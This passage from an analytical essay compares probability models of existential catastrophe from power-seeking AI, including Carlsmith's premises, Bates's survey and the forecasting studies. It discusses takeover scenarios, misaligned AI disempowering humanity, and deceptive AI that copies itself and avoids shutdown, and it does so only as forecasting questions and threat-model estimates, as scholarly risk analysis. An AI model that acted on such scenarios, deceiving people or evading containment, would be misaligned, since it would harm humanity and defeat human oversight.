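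The weights can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose a user takes 5% from Carlsmith's premises and 30% from the comparison with a new species. A simple weighted average is 11% if Carlsmith's premises count three times as much, and 17.5% if the two count equally. If the outside view were 1% instead of 30%, the same weights would give 4% and 3%. Participants in a later workshop on the model favoured equal weights, which give outside views more influence than the model's default setting does.

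The main sensitivity result in the article about the model concerns meta-uncertainty, and the article does not rank the six premises. Starting from Carlsmith's own answers, Martin and his colleagues widened the spread around all six premises by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved.

The fall to 0.75% applies only to the runs centred on Carlsmith's answers, and the article gives other percentiles for other settings. When the model centres each premise on the median of all the reviewers and uses their spread, about 10% of the simulated totals are above 17% and about 5% are above 27%. For another selection, the median is about 1%, and 10% of the totals are above 15%.

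### Why doubt lowers the median

It would be odd if being less sure of our beliefs made the world safer. Two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, illustrate the problem. The steps in the third column are things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while those in the last column are things that must go right for people to be safe.

| First step | Second step | Risk if catastrophe needs both steps | Risk if safety needs both steps |
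|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Mean | | 25% | 75% |
| Median | | 9% | 91% |

If both steps were 50%, the risk would be 25% in the third column and 75% in the last. Spreading the estimates out to reflect uncertainty leaves both means unchanged, but it lowers the median risk to 9% in the third column and raises it to 91% in the last. In the third column, one low value is enough to make the product small, and a high value for the other step can't make up for it. In the last column, the same effect makes safety look less likely.

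The mean stays put because of a standard identity:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The covariance is zero when the model draws the steps independently, so the mean of the product depends only on the means of the steps. The product's mean still falls very slightly in the MTAIR model, because widening the spread while holding each premise's median fixed shifts the premise's mean a little.

The fall in the median is therefore no reason to think the risk is lower. But the two columns make different claims about the world, so rewording one does not produce the other. Carlsmith also stated his argument in terms of things going well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is equivalent to his 5% chance of catastrophe. He did not claim that safety requires several things all to go right.

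### The dispute over Bates's 1.6%

Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across 5,000 simulated runs. The ordinary mean of the same runs is about 9.65%. The Future Fund had offered prizes for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates, and 3% was low enough to count as a major change. Bates's result was below that threshold only when averaged with the geometric mean of odds.

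One reader, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest, argued that bets should be based on the ordinary mean. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and you think the two are equally likely. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The ordinary mean is 25%, so over 100 such bets you should expect to win about 25, gaining $2,000 on those and losing $1,500 on the rest. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, which gives about 9%, you would refuse the bets and miss an average gain of $5 on each.

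Another reader found a simpler problem. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of Bates's runs, so even if it were zero in all the others, the overall risk would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from several people who are about equally well informed. The reader from the FTX Foundation recommended pooling the answers to each question this way before multiplying them to calculate the risk. For Bates's survey, that method gives 18.7%, whereas multiplying each respondent's answers first and then taking the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%.

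The order matters because this average gives extra weight to answers near 0% and near 100%. Extreme values tended to raise the averages for the individual steps, because most of those answers were fairly high, but they lowered the average of the products, which were mostly low. When Bates dropped the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few people who gave very low answers, some of whom may not have meant them precisely.

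Bates replied that the choice between the two averages was a side issue. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean, saw no decisive principle in favour of either, and wanted readers to look at the whole distribution. To explain why, Bates imagined a neighbourhood where houses have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells a homeowner that one bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. The owner of a badly wired house should sell or rewire it, while the owner of a normal one can save money on insurance. The 10% average is a poor guide for either owner, so it is most useful to find out who did the wiring.

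This is a good argument for looking at distributions when they describe different kinds of house or world, but Bates's distribution describes different answers to a survey. One respondent might think our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and consider both equally likely. Both would answer 50%, although only the second believes that we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one. A wide spread of answers therefore isn't enough to establish Bates's claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%, though the claim could still be true.

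### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Bates used the simulation method of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who were trying to explain the Fermi paradox, which is that we see no alien civilisations even though many estimates imply there should be plenty. They also multiplied many uncertain numbers, and their result did depend on the spread of those numbers.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies parameters to estimate the number of civilisations, and uses the result to estimate how likely it is that there are none besides ours. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion other civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so an empty sky would be no surprise. An analyst who replaced the distribution with its average would miss this.

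In Carlsmith's model, the product is already the probability of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use 18%. Greater uncertainty about the risk therefore doesn't make catastrophe less likely if the mean stays the same, whereas greater uncertainty about the number of civilisations can make it more likely that we are alone, by making very low numbers more likely.

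The median is still useful for some purposes, such as describing what a typical expert thinks, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, which is usually what people using these models want to know. Choosing between a mean and a median can change the published figure enormously, but there is little to argue about once the question is clear. The choice between a conjunctive and a disjunctive model is harder because it depends on facts about AI and institutions.

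### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Soares thinks the format of Carlsmith's argument largely explains Carlsmith's low estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, which keeps their answers near 50%. With n steps, this pushes the overall probability towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. If the argument instead required several things to go right for people to survive, the same habit would push the risk towards 98.4% with six steps or 87.5% with three. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination in stages and put them much too low.

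Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts, and that we should assess them by multiplying the probabilities of each step. An example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. This takes skill in judging how many separate steps a claim has. He thought three was close to the minimum for his own argument, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it.

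To show what the opposite format feels like, Soares offered an argument with three requirements for survival:

- people have at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- alignment turns out to be pretty easy (75%);
- the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent (60%).

Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers were only an illustration, and Carlsmith objected that the result depends mostly on the assumption that people need all three. For example, a competent research community might succeed in under 20 years. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the requirements weren't met, the overall chance of survival would be 46%. That is a larger increase than would come from being certain that any one of the three would be met.

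Soares also gives a fuller list of what he thinks has to go right. At least one leading organisation must have enough time to build an AI, align it and use it to prevent disaster. Researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology to someone less careful. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He accepts that a society competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others, so lengthening the list can't push the chance of survival towards zero. His estimate of ruin is high mainly because he doesn't expect people to handle AI competently.

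A reader pointed out that the list omits an assumption it depends on, which is that an early misaligned AI would defeat any attempt to stop it. In Carlsmith's model this is the Disempowerment premise, to which the superforecasters gave a probability one eighth of his. A model in which disaster is the default can therefore leave the most disputed assumption unnoticed, because it never assigns that assumption a probability.

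Lifland makes a more modest version of the case. He thinks that asking how an existential catastrophe might happen leads people to picture one AI system trying to take over, and that they should also ask how we could reach a stable state where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. The two questions can feel very different when there are many developers. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40%. The failures are unlikely to be independent, but someone who thinks only about a typical developer will still underestimate the total risk.

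Carlsmith agreed that people may need to reach such a state, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought that requiring a good future in general was too broad, because the future could also fall short through deliberate misuse, disasters unrelated to AI, or mere mediocrity.

### The case for many routes to safety

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Success without dignity* that people might avoid an AI takeover even if they handle the problem badly. He puts the chance of avoiding one at more than 10% even if the research field that studies the danger stops growing and finds no surprising new ideas.

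His story starts with AI at roughly human level, which he thinks could be easy to align. Companies might train some AIs to look for dangerous behaviour in others, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and check what is going on inside their models. They would have commercial reasons to do much of this anyway. If it worked, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

The next danger would be more capable systems and more careless developers, but Karnofsky sees several ways to deal with it. The AIs might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve. They might produce evidence of danger clear enough that governments impose strict standards and monitoring. Or they might get so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable systems. Any of these might be enough. He compares the safeguards to a mosquito net with gaping holes, which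 can still stop someone getting malaria.

Karnofsky admits that the story is vague and relies on luck. It also argues only that the chance of survival is above 10%, which could still leave takeover as by far the most likely outcome. But that figure assumes the world makes very little extra effort. Showing that survival doesn't require everything to go right is also enough to weaken a purely disjunctive model.

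He considers three reasons his picture might be hopeless, and thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before there are aligned systems to help them. It might be very hard to reach even human-level ability without also producing ambitious, misaligned goals. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe.

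As with the safety measures in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the result depends heavily on how the three objections combine. If each has an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance of doom is 78% if any one is enough and 6% if all three are needed. Arguing that each objection is probably wrong therefore doesn't by itself show whether doom is likely.

Martin and his colleagues treat the choice between the two kinds of model as uncertain too. If people mostly follow their incentives until something stops them, disaster may be the default and safety may need several successes. But people have usually got through earlier dangers without a clear plan for permanent safety, and a model that requires one may leave out that possibility. They suggest building and comparing both kinds, which seems sensible, although their own 2023 model includes only Carlsmith's version in detail.

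### How much of the disagreement is structural

We can test this with Soares's own numbers, because he filled in both Carlsmith's six premises and the three-premise version. His off-the-cuff answers to the six were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for the three. Replacing Carlsmith's inputs with Soares's therefore raises the estimate from 5% to 69% without changing the structure. Switching to the three-premise version adds only 8 percentage points. On a log scale, the inputs account for about 96% of the gap between the 5% and 77% estimates, or about 79% if we measure the chance of survival instead.

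Soares could answer that using six inputs led Carlsmith to choose low ones. Some evidence supports this, because Bates's respondents and the superforecasters both gave direct estimates of total risk that were higher than the products of their estimates for each step. A better test, which none of these surveys included, would be to divide a group at random, ask half about the steps to catastrophe and half about the steps to survival, and see whether the two resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

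We can also estimate the effect of leaving things out of a model. Let P be the product of Carlsmith's six premises, and let q be the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe even though at least one premise is false:

total = P + (1 − P) × q

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his product, which implies a q of about 1–2%. If q were 10%, the total would be 14.6%, more than the 12.8% that results from setting either Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment to 100%. Lifland's six answers multiply to 30%, but he put the probability of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35–40%. That implies a q of at most 7–14%, because the 35–40% also includes other dangers, such as misuse.

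Carlsmith doubts that his premises miss much. Nearly every catastrophe scenario includes enormous damage and the loss of human control, and he thinks most of the plausible ones also include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. The main exception he could think of, apart from systems that nobody had much incentive to build, was that alignment might be easy but people might fail at it anyway. Still, leaving q out of the formula is the same as setting it to zero, and few people would defend zero as an estimate.

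A model's structure also affects which inputs are worth trying to change. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a 20% chance of working. If people need all three to survive, their chance of survival is 0.8%, and doubling the chance that one safeguard works adds 0.8 percentage points. If any one is enough, the chance of survival starts at 49%, and the same improvement adds 13 points. Karnofsky similarly concludes that someone who thinks survival needs a miracle has reason to concentrate on buying time and finding brilliant new ideas, while someone who sees many routes to safety can expect ordinary work on alignment, standards and security to help.

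## Whether the rankings survive correlated or redrawn steps

Every ranking of the premises depends on whether the analyst treats people's answers to different premises as related, and on where the analyst divides one premise from the next. These choices have little to do with AI, but either can change which premise ranks first.

### Answers that move together

Bates's simulation and the 2023 MTAIR model both draw a value for each step separately, so a single run can combine a pessimist's answer on alignment with an optimist's answer on containment. Few people hold both views. Among Carlsmith and the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered every question, the correlation between answers on Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment is 0.75 on a log scale.

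Drawing each step's probability separately leaves out the covariance between the steps. In the earlier example, where two steps are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, separate draws give a mean product of 25%. If the steps are always low together or high together, the product is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, so its mean is 41%, and the 16-point difference is the covariance. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% for separate draws and 27% for steps that move together.

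The reviewers' table shows a similar effect. Multiplying each of the ten people's own answers together and then averaging the results gives a risk of 10.6%. Drawing each step's answer separately at random from the ten lowers that average by almost half, to 5.6%.

They also change the ranking. The table below is a new calculation for the nine people other than Thorstad.

| Premise | Share of spread, answers mixed at random | Share of spread, each person's answers kept together |
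|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 14% | 20% |
| Incentives | 4% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 22% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 35% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 21% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 4% | 11% |

High-impact failures ranks first by a clear margin in the first column but fourth in the second. Its lead again comes from the first anonymous reviewer. Once this reviewer's answers are mixed with other people's, the high ones on Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment no longer offset the low one on High-impact failures. If Thorstad is included, Alignment difficulty ranks first in both columns.

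Bates admitted in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". One example was whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. If that were the best route to AGI, alignment might be easy because the copy would have human values, so a run that took this route should also draw an easier alignment problem. Bates experimented with a fix and didn't think the objection was fatal, but concluded that the job needed a better statistician. Carlsmith had also tried drawing the probabilities of his premises from ranges, and noted that this missed some correlations.

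The problem weakens Bates's case for asking about containment first. If the survey's answers on containment and alignment are correlated as the reviewers' are, each is partly a proxy for the other, and the two may differ less than they appear to in how well they separate safe runs from dangerous ones.

It also matters why the answers move together. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith suggested that several premises might become more likely at once if AI capabilities advanced very quickly or ended up concentrated in few hands, or if society were generally incompetent. He also suggested that people's answers could move together because they depend on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right about things in general, even if the events the premises describe are not linked. Carlsmith saw little direct connection between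 how hard alignment is and how well society responds.

Doubling Carlsmith's figure for Alignment difficulty to 80%, with the other steps held fixed, would double his total to about 10%. If Disempowerment rose with it as much as it tends to among the nine people, the total would reach 17%. The 17% figure is a reasonable guess about what a person with the higher alignment figure would believe, but it is a poor guide to what better alignment research would achieve unless aligned AIs would help people contain misaligned ones.

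### Moving the boundaries

Martin and his colleagues suggested shortening Carlsmith's model to three steps. Their version merges Timelines with Incentives, keeps Alignment difficulty, and merges the last three premises into the chance of a takeover given misaligned AI. The log of a merged step is the sum of the logs of its parts, so we can add the parts' shares of the spread to get the merged step's share.

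| Step | Share of spread without Thorstad | Share of spread with Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives | 22% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 47% |
| Takeover given misalignment | 53% | 43% |

Without Thorstad, Alignment difficulty tied for first place in the six-premise version, but the takeover step now has twice its share, even though nobody's answers have changed. With Thorstad included, Alignment difficulty stays narrowly ahead.

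An analyst could just as reasonably merge High-impact failures with Alignment difficulty, since together they describe developers releasing misaligned systems that do serious damage. Without Thorstad, that merged step would account for 42% of the spread, compared with 25% for Disempowerment, so whether Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment ranks higher depends on which one includes High-impact failures.

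Swing has the same weakness. Carlsmith's own three-premise version assigns 65% to Timelines, 35% to alignment and 20% to a catastrophic takeover, and the total is still about 5%. Certainty about takeover would multiply that total by 5 and certainty about alignment by only 2.9, whereas Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment tie at 2.5 in his longer version. Splitting a premise makes it look less important. If Alignment difficulty's 40% were the product of two steps at 63% each, certainty about either step would multiply the total by only 1.6.

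To check whether the results would still lean towards low risk, Bates also tried a model with four steps instead of six. It merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, and the use of AGI in the real world with its access to high-impact resources. Very low totals became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly moved and the results still leaned towards low risk. Bates did not compare the steps again, and still drew the probabilities for the four steps independently.

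The survey's averages suggest that containment would still have had the largest effect. Multiplying the averages for scaling and catastrophe gives 50% for the merged step, so certainty about that step would double the total. Certainty about the misuse step or alignment would still multiply the total by 1.60 or 1.37, respectively. Some of the merged step's larger effect comes from uncertainty about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is separate from containment.

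A more robust comparison picks one event and measures how much of the disagreement comes before it and how much after. Merging or splitting steps on one side of the event can't change the result. If the event is Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage, the premises up to and including it account for 64% of the spread among the ten people in the reviewers' table, and the later premises account for 36%. Leaving out Thorstad doesn't change either figure, and leaving out the first anonymous reviewer as well changes them only to 61% and 39%.

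On the same test, 92% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the steps after the damage. So the reviewers disagree mostly about whether misaligned AI will do enormous harm, while the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mostly about what would happen afterwards. Redrawing the steps on either side of the damage will not reconcile these two results.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

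Merging the published answers leaves each person's total unchanged, but people might have answered differently if asked about fewer steps. This is part of Soares's charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, in which people keep each answer close to 50% and may also not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they answer the later ones.

The steps that either all have a 10% chance of going wrong or all have a 90% chance illustrate the second mistake. At the start, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong. If the first goes wrong, there is a 90% chance that the steps are the high-risk kind, so the chance that the second goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If that goes wrong too, the chance for the third is 89%. The correct chance that all three go wrong is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, while a forecaster who uses 50% for every step gets 12.5%.

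The multiplication itself is sound:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps always gives the probability that they all happen, and correct conditional probabilities already account for correlation between steps. Estimates go wrong when the conditional probabilities are wrong, or when they treat a step as necessary even though catastrophe could happen without it. Carlsmith argued that a good argument should make whatever links the steps a separate premise. For example, if Donald Trump won each stage of the 2016 nomination because he was a very effective campaigner, forecasters should have estimated the probability that he was one. Carlsmith also warned that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

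If Soares is right, the ranking changes along with the total. Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking of revising his Disempowerment estimate to reflect a closer link with the trillion dollars of damage. If he raised it from 40% to 60%, certainty about Disempowerment would multiply his total by 1.7 instead of 2.5, and Alignment difficulty alone would have the largest swing. On Soares's six answers, Timelines has the largest swing because 85% is his lowest figure. He says most of our chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects.

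One way to test for the multiple-stage fallacy is to compare people's direct estimates of the overall risk with the product of their answers for the individual steps. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, and in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he gave the fallacy as a reason for the difference. The other nine people's overall figures are all within a percentage point of their products. Many of them may have calculated those figures by multiplying, though, so the match is not strong evidence against the fallacy.

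Garfinkel explained under the same post that he got his 0.4% by multiplying his answers together. He said the size of the result had surprised him and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of steps had biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument really does have many parts.

Direct estimates also exceeded the products in the surveys, which again suggests that multiplying the steps biases the total downward. The gap was proportionally largest for the superforecasters, whose product was the smallest. But people may also be reluctant to state a very small probability for something frightening, which would make the direct estimates too high. Bates's direct question also didn't limit respondents to catastrophes that pass through every step. The evidence supports some downward bias, probably larger where the totals are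 small, but it can't show which premise the bias affects most.

### What respondents think the premises mean

Participants in the workshop on the 2023 MTAIR model had a more basic complaint, that several premises are hard to interpret precisely. They took Alignment difficulty to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. On that reading, careful developers might also have aligned systems that could help with defence. Anyone estimating the later premises then has to average over worlds with strong defences, worlds where every system is misaligned, and worlds where one system takes over before anyone can respond.

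They also found that the threshold of a trillion dollars of damage didn't suit some kinds of takeover. An AI that gained power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might do little visible damage before it won. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. This is a problem for the before-and-after comparison, because people who agree about what will happen might still put it on different sides of the threshold.

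Bates found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Only some assumed that no other existential catastrophe would happen first. In Carlsmith's table, the second anonymous reviewer put Catastrophe far below 0.1%, while everyone else who answered gave it at least 50%. According to a note beside the figure, the reviewer may have misread the premise.

People who agree on the overall risk can appear to disagree because they interpret a premise differently. Suppose two people both put the chance of a seriously damaging misaligned system at 24%. One reads Alignment difficulty broadly and answers 80% for it and 30% for High-impact failures. The other reads it narrowly and answers 40% and 60%. A simulation that draws the answer to each premise separately will sometimes combine the two high answers to get 48% and sometimes the two low ones to get 12%, although neither person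 believes either figure.

Several participants wanted to split Alignment difficulty into two premises, one for how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and one for how hard it is to build aligned ones. This would make the answers easier to interpret, but it would also divide the premise's share of the spread. Alignment difficulty could then rank lower even if no one had become more optimistic about alignment.

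Comparing two rankings requires knowing the exact wording and boundaries of each one's steps and what each answer takes for granted. It also requires knowing whose answers each ranking uses, over what range, whether it keeps each person's answers together, and whether it measures swing, share of spread or something else. "Alignment matters most" and "containment matters most" leave out nearly all of this. A full statement of the reviewers' ranking would be that Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each account for about 25% of the spread in log totals when the calculation uses Carlsmith's six conditional premises, leaves out Thorstad, keeps each person's answers together and divides joint effects equally.

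## Which observable events would move forecasters' estimates

Many of the problems with these rankings arise because people interpret the same premise differently. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by describing a future event precisely, then asking people how likely it is and how much it would change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies of this kind between 2022 and 2023. The studies show what would change people's estimates, which may differ from what would change the risk itself.

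### Value of information and value of discrimination

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 10%. Value of information measures how much she should expect to learn from the outcome:

value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

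C is the event and U is the catastrophe. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With natural logs, D is 0.028 for the rise to 30% and 0.037 for the fall to 10%, so the value is 0.032. The studies also express this value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who starts at 20%, the maximum is 0.50, so the event scores 6.5%. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise her estimate to 90% scores only 2.3%, because it is so unlikely.

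Value of discrimination measures how much finding out whether an event happens would narrow the disagreement between two people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who puts extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement. But an event can be very informative to one person and still leave the two further apart.

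### Questions from 24 interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would most change their estimates. Most interviews covered a sequence of increasingly worrying events at three successive dates. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

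Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts rated random selections from most of that shortlist. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10). The popular questions were a weak comparison because they weren't written to predict extinction. For example, one asks whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess.

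The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues didn't sort the questions by the assumptions in Carlsmith's model, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts | Closest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked | Correction |
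| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% | Correction |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% | Timelines and Incentives |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% | Alignment difficulty |
| Experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% | None |
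| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% | Alignment difficulty |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% | Alignment difficulty |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% | Alignment difficulty |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% | Incentives |
| AI matches human intelligence (a popular website question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% | Timelines |

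The experts' two highest scores are for questions about alignment. The superforecasters' two highest are for harms that people have failed to prevent or put right, which fits the low probability that superforecasters gave Disempowerment when they reviewed Carlsmith's premises. Competition scores low with both groups. Although they gave an arms race a probability of just under 40%, news of one would hardly have changed their estimates.

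The questions don't fully separate the assumptions, though. "No aligned AGI exists" would also be true if nobody had built AGI. That may be why the superforecasters would, on average, become less worried if it came true, while the experts would become more worried. The pathogen question matters here because the forecasts in both studies are about extinction or collapse, whereas Carlsmith's model also includes a future in which people survive but have no power over what happens.

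The superforecasters' ranking is also very fragile. One person accounted for most of the second event's average score of 3.55%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. One person's strong opinion also raised the top-ranked event's score. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group.

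The superforecasters' answers also changed considerably. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their one-minute scores and their scores two months later was only 0.03. All the respondents first gave the revenue question a score of zero, but it later came second among the 2030 questions. Scores for questions with later deadlines were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, though some of the lower-scoring questions changed rank.

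The experts' preference for later questions has better support. Questions with deadlines from 2040 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions (p = .043), and the difference remained when McCaslin and colleagues removed any one question or respondent. So the experts apparently expected to learn little by 2030 that would settle the matter.

In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk under every combination of four high-scoring events: the million deaths, the loss of access to services, the pathogen and the power-seeking system. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' existing estimate.

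### What each group would learn by 2030

The other study brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

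The two groups' estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could describe the other's main arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues' narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, doesn't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 1% probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the worried group gave 32%.

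The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible events and collected forecasts on the most promising. The table shows some of the results. Its middle columns give the median value of information as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of disagreement that each event would remove for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. A negative figure means the pair should expect to disagree more.

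| Event by 2030, unless stated | Value to worried group | Value to sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
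| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| AI transforms economic growth by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

The evaluator question did the most to bring the groups together, but the effect was small. In the pair in the middle of the range, the worried participant started at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. If an evaluator such as METR found the dangerous abilities, their estimates would move to 30.5% and 0.22%, widening the gap. If no evaluator found them by the end of 2030, the estimates would move to 19.4% and just under 0.2%. The pair's combined views give the finding a 22% chance. With that probability, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35%, because they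 measure disagreement on a log scale.

The gap would narrow mainly because the worried participant would lower their estimate if nothing alarming were found. An alarming finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%, and that sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance.

The effects are small partly for a mathematical reason. If two people agree on how likely an event is, learning the outcome can't change the expected gap between their estimates in percentage points, provided the more worried person stays more worried. An event can remove a lot of disagreement only if they disagree about how likely it is. The low scores therefore suggest that the groups' main dispute isn't over what will happen by 2030. Evidence from the next few years could still be useful, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how several events together would change people's estimates.

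The theoretical solution to alignment is the event that best shows what drives the estimates. Both groups gave it a 5% chance. It would cut the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%. Alignment difficulty seems to drive the worried group's estimate and to have almost no influence on the sceptics', who expected other obstacles to prevent a catastrophe anyway. However, the worried group would choose the experts who judged the solution, so the sceptics' estimate may have stayed the same because they distrusted those experts.

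Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Forecasters would learn little from the answer about what drives the risk, because it would not show what had persuaded those people. Several popular topics, including whether the US government would require testing before companies release AI systems, had no informational value to the median member of either group.

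Rosenberg and colleagues also identified each participant's single most informative question, with a median score of 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Those figures are probably too high, because choosing the highest-scoring of more than 30 rough answers favours those that errors happened to inflate. The two studies can't confirm each other, because all eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had taken part in this project, and McCaslin and colleagues recruited their experts from its list of candidates.

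### What they disagreed about instead

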